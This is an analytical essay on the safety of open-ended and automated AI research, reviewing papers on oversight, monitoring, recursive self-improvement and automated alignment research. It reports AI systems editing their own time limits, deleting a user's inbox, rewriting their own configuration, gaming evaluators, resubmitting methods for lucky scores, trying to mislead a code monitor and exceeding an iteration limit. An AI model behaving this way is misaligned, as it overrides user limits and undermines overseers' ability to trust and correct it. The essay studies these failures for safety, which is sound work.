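The claim that safety requires foresight is the most doubtful of the three, because it doesn't distinguish between foreseeing a system's ideas and foreseeing its actions. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that went against a rule of thumb Go players learn as children, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. Nobody had predicted the move, but it was harmless because the program could only place stones.

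A formula from a more recent paper makes the point exact. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, write h(A) for the harm that an artefact A does and Mₜ for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and the artefact counts as acceptably safe if Rₜ(A) ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed threshold. A safety check fails over time if one artefact passes and a later one has a risk above ε.

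Novelty alone doesn't imply such a failure. If no artefact the system can produce does more than ε harm, the risk stays below the threshold however surprising the artefacts become. The formula also misses dangers that the observer couldn't already estimate. It calculates both risks from the same knowledge Mₜ, so a harmful artefact that looks safe would pass.

Limiting actions also takes some foresight. Researchers trained a neural network to control a Swiss tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the plasma physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain, and the physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again. The team removed the coils from the network's available actions and retrained it, and the new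 controller worked without the strain. The team added this limit only after the experts had seen the problem happen, because the rule was so obvious to the experts that they had never written it down.

Some ideas are also dangerous in themselves. A system that can only write text could still describe a new pathogen, and someone else could make it. A discovery has to leave the sandbox to be useful, so the most important decision may be whether to release it. Limits work only if the system can't change them, and the first AI Scientist could change any time limit in its own script.

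### Understanding and guidance

Hughes and colleagues accept most of this. They describe open-ended search as an unusually aggressive form of exploration, and suggest borrowing reinforcement learning methods that keep an exploring agent away from dangerous states or penalise large side effects. They want researchers to include safety in the minimum specification of an open-ended system rather than add it later.

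Their main argument for this comes from their definition of open-endedness. If the artefacts become too complex for people to understand, people can no longer guide the search. They also stop learning from it, so for human observers the system is no longer open-ended. A system worth building therefore has to make sure its observers can still understand what it produces, perhaps by teaching them.

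This gives researchers a good reason to work on explanation, but it gives less protection than it seems to. A system that its observers could no longer understand would stop counting as open-ended, but it would keep running. A system can also be harmful even if people understand it. For example, a laboratory that published ever deadlier toxins, each building on the last, could meet the criteria for both novelty and learnability.

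Guidance is a separate problem. A system free to explore all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems, so Hughes and colleagues want it to accept direction and to bring important surprises to people's attention. They consider it an open problem to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended, which is the same tension Ecoffet described. They also expect failures that nobody can predict, such as two safe systems that interact badly. They hope for safety methods that grow stronger with each failure, though this works only if people survive the failure and notice it.

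### The case that the risks are underexplored

Sheth and colleagues, who work at two German research institutes, argue that existing safety methods don't fit open-ended systems. Developers usually assume a fixed objective and test a finished model once. An open-ended system keeps changing, so a test result can become outdated. Bad outcomes are also hard to trace to their causes, because rerunning the system from a slightly different start may produce a very different outcome.

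They take their examples from OpenClaw, the agent program that Kirgis and colleagues used for their research agents. One agent was told to ask before acting on a user's email. As its working memory filled up, the program condensed the earlier text and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

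These reports describe real failures, but neither agent was searching for novelty. The first forgot a rule, and the second changed its own instructions. The failures are better evidence about long-running agents that can modify themselves than about open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues call them precursors and say that many of the risks also occur, in weaker form, in partly open-ended systems.

The mitigations they propose fall into four groups:

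- **Oversight.** Cheap monitors screen every artefact and pass doubtful ones to stronger models or to people. The overseers keep learning as the system changes.
- **Constraints.** The search stays close to behaviour already known to be safe, or each artefact may be only slightly more complex than the last. Some rules apply whatever the system discovers.
- **Adaptive alignment.** Developers keep updating the training signals that represent human preferences.
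- **Evaluation.** The tests change along with the system, and testers attack the whole process and not only a single model.

Sheth and colleagues don't present these research directions as solutions. A search that stays close to known safe behaviour could still travel far in small steps, but every step would depend on the previous safety judgement being right. Ecoffet and colleagues had suggested a way to measure how much such constraints reduce what a search finds. A program that fills a map with many kinds of solution would get lists of desirable and forbidden kinds, and would have to find good examples of the desirable kinds without ever finding a good example of a forbidden one. Researchers could then compare how much it found with and without the prohibition.

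Sheth and colleagues describe a trilemma of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They give no proof, and the trilemma can hold only for a system that is already as good as possible. A careless laboratory could add a fast automatic check and become safer without losing speed or novelty. Sheth and colleagues also first say that people must address the risks "before further development", but later say that they don't want to restrict development broadly.

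### Selection, verification and human judgement

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues reply that people can keep the benefits of open-ended search if they define the problem well, check the results rigorously and use expert judgement. Clune and Lehman co-wrote the paper, six years after they and Ecoffet set out the safety problem.

The best example comes from quantum optics, where Mario Krenn wrote a program that arranged virtual lasers, crystals and beam splitters and calculated the result. He gave it enough equipment for two pairs of entangled photons, each with three possible joint states, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found ten. After several days, Krenn and his supervisor worked out that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. People then generalised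 the idea by hand, and other groups have since confirmed some of the predictions that followed.

This search was well protected because the program acted only in simulation, a calculation could confirm the result, and experts studied it before anyone built anything. Machine learning research is harder to check. Reviewers missed errors in the AI Scientist's papers, for example. Verification also tests only whether a result is true, not whether it is safe to publish, so a correct recipe for a poison would pass.

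Systems can evolve or learn to get around the checks placed on them. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The researchers tested each mutant in isolation and removed the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. In another case, a person watching through a camera judged whether a robot had grasped an object, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object. Dharna and colleagues therefore don't think manual inspection can keep up with increasingly capable systems. They expect to need automated defences, but admit that an AI system might game those too.

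### Weston and Foerster's alternative

Another answer is to keep people involved in the research itself, not just in checking it. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that AI developers should build systems that are good at doing AI research with people, so that both improve, instead of aiming for systems that improve themselves on their own. Both authors list their affiliation as FAIR at Meta, so this is not FLAIR work. It is a short position paper with no experiments.

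They want to treat collaboration as a skill that developers can measure and train. Coding improved when companies built benchmarks and training data for it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same of research collaboration. Their programme covers the whole cycle:

- People and AI choose the problem together, looking at where current systems fail.
- They build the benchmark, propose methods and design the experiments.
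- They run the experiments and analyse the errors, which leads to the next problem.
- They use the same cycle to develop safety methods and the values an AI system should follow.
- Larger groups of people and AI systems debate a problem and look for agreement.

Weston and Foerster contrast this with end-to-end systems and cite The AI Scientist, which Foerster helped supervise. They write that the goal should be better research, not faster production of papers.

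They think this is safer for several reasons. People can redirect the work at every step and see more of how it proceeds. An autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out human needs. Researchers could also use AI's growing abilities to improve safety, for example with a system good enough at theory to help prove other systems safe. They think some present harms occur because models aren't capable enough, such as when a model fails to detect that a user is tricking it into breaking its rules.

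That last point conflicts with much of the evidence in *AI Finds A Way*. Dharna and colleagues argue that greater capability can make models better at exploiting loopholes, because they understand what their evaluators expect. Greater capability probably reduces mistakes but worsens gaming, so the net effect depends on which kind of failure is more common.

Weston and Foerster also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. The safety benefit therefore has to come from what people learn and decide before then.

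### What people add, for now

There is some evidence that people still make the research better. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a FAIR team that included Weston but not Foerster (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had an agent built on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for other research agents. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was nearly useless for finding weaknesses, because Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on it.

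In one directed project, the benchmark tested whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person had given only a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 when a person had written detailed instructions and chosen the sources. In another project, on avoiding research ideas known to have failed, it scored 90.7 and 84.4 respectively.

The comparison is rough because there was only one undirected run, and the system chose the subject itself. Each benchmark also had only ten tasks, and Muse Spark judged whether the benchmarks were valid. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

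*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, a 2026 paper covering eleven experiments, reached a similar conclusion about people's role. It found that the AI usually needed no help choosing a technical direction, but that human judgement was essential for noticing a wrong baseline or a misidentified file. In one experiment, the AI exceeded its limit of twenty rounds on its own initiative to improve the result.

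Having people present doesn't guarantee that they exercise this judgement. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, watched twelve researchers in three teams use AI tools for 100 minutes. The teams logged 33 exchanges with the AI. They accepted one result outright and recorded no decision for 27. They may have evaluated some of these without writing it down, and the deadline was artificial. But AI tools can easily produce more than a group can discuss, and human oversight is then only nominal.

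### When the human is the slow step

The main objection to co-improvement is that competition may remove people as soon as they slow the work down. A little arithmetic shows how strong the pressure could become. If people do a share s of the work in each research cycle and AI does the rest k times faster than before, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If 20% of the work stays at human speed (s = 0.2) and AI does the rest 100 times faster (k = 100), the whole process becomes 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that factor above 5. A competitor that automated everything at the same speed and quality would get the full 100-fold speedup. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same bottleneck, in which a shortage of human labour limits progress if AI can help with only some parts of research.

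Companies seem to feel such pressure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes him as evidence that the idea has reached the largest companies. He is only one former employee, but he had worked at both companies.

Weston and Foerster don't discuss this objection directly. Their closest reply is that co-improvement is also the fastest route, because people and AI are good at different things. If so, a company that removed its researchers would fall behind. This is plausible while people contribute something that AI can't, as in Li's experiment. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass humans at every task by a large margin. After that, keeping researchers would slow a company down, and speed would become a reason to remove them.

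Weston and Foerster hope that people will always be a necessary part of decisions. If AI can do everything better, people will be necessary only if a law, an agreement between companies or a company's own rules require it. Weston and Foerster propose no such requirement. A rule that bound only careful companies would not solve the competitive problem.

Another possible reply is to ask less of people. In Li's experiment, detailed direction at the start made a large difference, and giving it need not take much time. If people's share of the work fell from 20% to 2%, the cycle in the example would be 34 times faster instead of 4.8, and there would be less temptation to remove them. But they would have fewer chances to notice that something had gone wrong. This could work if they kept the important decisions, such as which problem to pursue and whether to release the result.

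### BOLD and DiscoGen

BOLD's stated aims are close to those of the 2025 paper. Jim Naismith, head of the University of Oxford's science division, says in the university's launch announcement that BOLD's "ambitious focus is to put the human in the loop". BOLD's plan for AI co-scientists also fits well with the collaboration the paper proposes. Both favour open science, but Weston and Foerster accept that researchers may have to withhold some results to prevent harm. The launch announcement mentions no such limit.

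DiscoGen, which Foerster helped supervise, takes a different approach. In their paper, Weston and Foerster argue against self-improvement, and they list systems that change their own code or learning algorithm as one form of it. A researcher could still work with an agent trained on DiscoGen, so the two projects aren't strictly incompatible. But Weston and Foerster observe that skills improve most when developers target them, and DiscoGen scores only the agent's code, so it rewards discovery without human help. To train for co-improvement, DiscoGen's designers could score a researcher and an agent working together, and test whether the researcher can explain why the new algorithm works.

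## Does this research speed up AI capabilities more than safety?

A research agent trained on DiscoGen could look for ways to make models safer and ways to make them more powerful. Whether safety or capabilities benefit more depends on who uses the methods and what they can measure.

One reason to think capabilities gain more is that environment design, evolved algorithms and research agents all need a metric to optimize, and capability research has many, such as game scores and test accuracy. FLAIR and its partners publish much of their code, so companies can use it. Companies could train better research agents on DiscoGen's tasks, and those competing on performance would have a strong incentive to do so. Researchers also take their ideas with them when they join companies.

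One argument against this concern is that a university lab makes little difference, because the largest developers automate far more research with their own tools. Outsiders can also check the lab's open work and may learn how such systems fail before more powerful ones exist. A program that searches for a better loss function can also search for one that makes a model more honest.

There is little direct evidence to settle this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that it is unclear whether AI raises productivity as much on safety teams as on other teams.

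### One domain in fourteen

Only one of DiscoGen's 14 domains, model unlearning, is directly about making AI systems safer. In unlearning, an algorithm makes a trained model lose particular knowledge or behaviour and keep the rest. Goldie and colleagues suggest supporting safety tasks to counter the risks of their work, and unlearning is their only example. Predicting traffic movements might help prevent road accidents, and predicting greenhouse gases has a social use, but neither makes an AI system easier to control. The remaining 11 domains are general areas or applications of machine learning.

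Unlearning accounts for one of the 60 editable modules and 85,176 of the 99.3 billion tasks, or fewer than one in a million. If users first choose a domain at random, one task in 14 will be about unlearning. These counts show only what the tasks are about. A better optimiser from another domain could also help train a model that detects harmful requests.

Goldie and colleagues argue that it is safer to train specialists in algorithm discovery than to build agents that are good at everything. People choose DiscoGen's problems and starting code, and only the agent's changes to certain files count. Goldie and colleagues don't believe the present domains could produce an unsafe task. But they accept that people could use the discovered algorithms for harm, and that DiscoGen speeds up the development of such algorithms.

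This argument is weaker for algorithm discovery than for other specialities, because an agent that could invent better learning algorithms for any field would help make every kind of AI system more capable. The published prompt-tuning results are still far from that.

### How the work reaches companies

FLAIR's clearest link to a frontier developer is Foerster's second post, at Meta. Jeff Clune and Cong Lu, two leading members of the AI Scientist team from outside FLAIR, have also gained a company affiliation. Their 2026 paper with Dharna and colleagues lists Recursive as a current affiliation for both, and notes that they did the work mainly at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. Both still list those institutions, so the new affiliation doesn't show that they have left academic research.

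Companies also support the Oxford work. Nvidia gave equipment for the DiscoGen experiments, Waymo funds one of the core contributors, and Foerster has research awards from Amazon and JPMorgan Chase. This shows that companies are interested, but not that they use the results.

There is less evidence that developers actually use FLAIR's work. Hugging Face's training library includes DiscoPOP, so developers can easily try it, and Meta staff have studied research agents with Foerster. Neither fact shows that a frontier developer has trained a released model with one of FLAIR's algorithms or task generators. Like DiscoGen's agents, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described below, improve a method against visible scores before a hidden test, but the two groups could easily have arrived at that design independently.

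Openness has helped outside critics. Luo and colleagues could test the template-free AI Scientist for hidden errors because its code was public. The first AI Scientist's edits to its own time limit also became public two years before the break-ins of 2026, but this warning didn't prevent them.

Goldie and colleagues hope that DiscoGen will make this research feasible outside the largest companies. That would help independent safety researchers, but also smaller companies that want to catch up. The argument that big developers don't need FLAIR's code doesn't apply to these smaller companies.

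### What the developers measure

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. The index uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

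Claude led 26% of the work in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None was at AL5. Mint puts Claude's starting share at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, which strongly supports the claim that the largest developers can automate research without a university's help. People can inspect little of this work. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

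The index, which Anthropic built from internal records including Slack messages, doesn't measure how much faster research has become. A task that Claude leads may be unimportant or take as long as before. Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, which evaluates AI models, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and notes that others at METR disagree.

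Even good code speeds up only part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also objected that the report did not account for the possibility of a large speedup before full automation.

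In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents still need help with research judgement.

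In one week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety, but for research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. Relative to its size, safety work therefore seems to have used AI more heavily than capability work did, which counts against the idea that automation helps capabilities more than safety. The Business Times reports that Anthropic counts computing that helps safety and capabilities equally as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher. However, these figures cover only one week and measure computing power, not research progress.

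### When faster research feeds on itself

A small effect on capabilities could become a large one if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, works out when this would happen.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A higher A gives more capable models, which then help to find the next improvement. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in A keeps accelerating, with no extra people or chips, if

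ε₁ + ε₂·ε₃ > 1.

Here ε₁ is the direct effect of A on the rate of improvement, ε₂ is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and ε₃ is the effect of A on capabilities. In most industries ε₁ is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. With invented values of 0.4, 1 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful to researchers and ε₂ rose to 1.5, the total would be 1.15 and growth would accelerate.

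Cunningham and his co-authors restate the condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4.0 at 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Because the effect seems to be growing, they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

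They also explain how acceleration could stop. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. A DiscoGen task that lets an agent rewrite a single module may face a similar limit.

AI could also improve quickly only at work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms and much of mathematics and coding. Safety research would then benefit only where its results are easy to check.

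### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence that automated research can serve safety comes from work at Anthropic, not Oxford. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents search for training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
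| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in an adversarial prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
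| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents work on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents write a survey of earlier methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it sees any results.
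3. A monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
5. A separate program scores the model, and the agent posts the result and starts again.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculates how much of the gap to a perfect score the method has closed. If the original model scored 0.6 and the new one scores 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method gets zero if the model's score on even one benchmark doesn't improve. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly reduce the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

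Scores rose for all ten failures. In every case, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the methods improved behaviour for almost every failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

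The agents largely used known approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, the method that DiscoPOP was meant to improve on.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had optimised for this audit, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

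### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

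Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The total time was similar, at 32 agent-hours (five agents working for 6.4 hours) and roughly 32 human hours per failure (about four ideas, at up to eight hours each). But the agents saw their scores and could adjust. Their result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving general ability, which is less surprising for untested ideas.

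The agents were cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each in model fees. A 48-hour run with five agents cost about $960, not counting the graphics chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

In another test, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that current agents may not need a researcher's starting idea for problems like these. But the agents in both groups read the same survey of published research, so the test doesn't show that they can do without human ideas.

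The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the team included none of them in its reported results. The count covers only the cheating that the team's monitoring caught.

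Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The training may also have damaged abilities that the team didn't measure. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas. The largest limit is that people had already identified the ten failures and built ways to measure them.

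### Research without a score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes scored work three times faster and unscored work 1.2 times faster. A capability project and a safety project would each have taken 100 days without AI:

| Project | Scored work | Unscored work | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80 days | 20 days | 43 days | 2.3 times |
| Safety | 30 days | 70 days | 68 days | 1.5 times |

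AI speeds up both projects, which would otherwise have finished together. But when the capability project ends on day 43, the safety project is only 63% complete. Chan and colleagues stress that the order matters, because a safeguard may come too late if the dangerous ability is developed first.

The real proportions are unknown, but there are good reasons to expect safety to have more unscored work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that capability researchers can usually train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Safety researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful one.

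They also have to combine the evidence. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but could miss it one time in ten if they share the same flaw. Agents built from the same model are likely to share flaws, so a large number of agreeing studies from them may provide little more evidence than one.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that faster automated research could make safety worse by producing convincing but false reassurance. When developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". In most sciences later experiments correct such errors, but in safety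 research people might not discover them until a dangerous model is already in use.

Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem as failures become harder to measure. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could not test hundreds of methods at 30 minutes each. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities.

People can reduce the amount of unscored work by building new benchmarks. Chan and colleagues write that automation could also give researchers more time for oversight, and that AI systems leave detailed logs that are easier to audit than a person's work. But they note that people might spend the extra time on capabilities instead. They want companies to track safety and capability progress separately, starting with staff surveys and tests of research agents.

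### Who wants the research paced

Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause frontier AI development. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The company wants a system that would let companies in several countries check that the others had also slowed or paused, because if one company stopped alone, another would take the lead. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it is on a path where AI makes research much more efficient but people still set the direction.

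In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* covers views from the rest of the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves safely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

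These views come from people with a lot at stake. A slowdown could protect the current leaders from competitors, and Nvidia earns more when companies build AI faster. These interests are a reason to look for commitments that outsiders can check, though they don't make any of these people wrong.

The proposals also mainly concern frontier companies, so they may not affect a university group that publishes a task generator. Weston and Foerster would keep people involved in research instead of limiting its speed. Goldie and colleagues likewise want automated discovery to complement researchers, and ask that DiscoGen include only broadly beneficial domains.

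Adding more safety domains to DiscoGen could shift the balance towards safety without slowing FLAIR's work. Goldie and colleagues invite outside contributions and say a new domain needs only mild changes to existing code. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks for ten alignment failures, which could be a starting point. The new domains would still cover only failures that people already know how to score.
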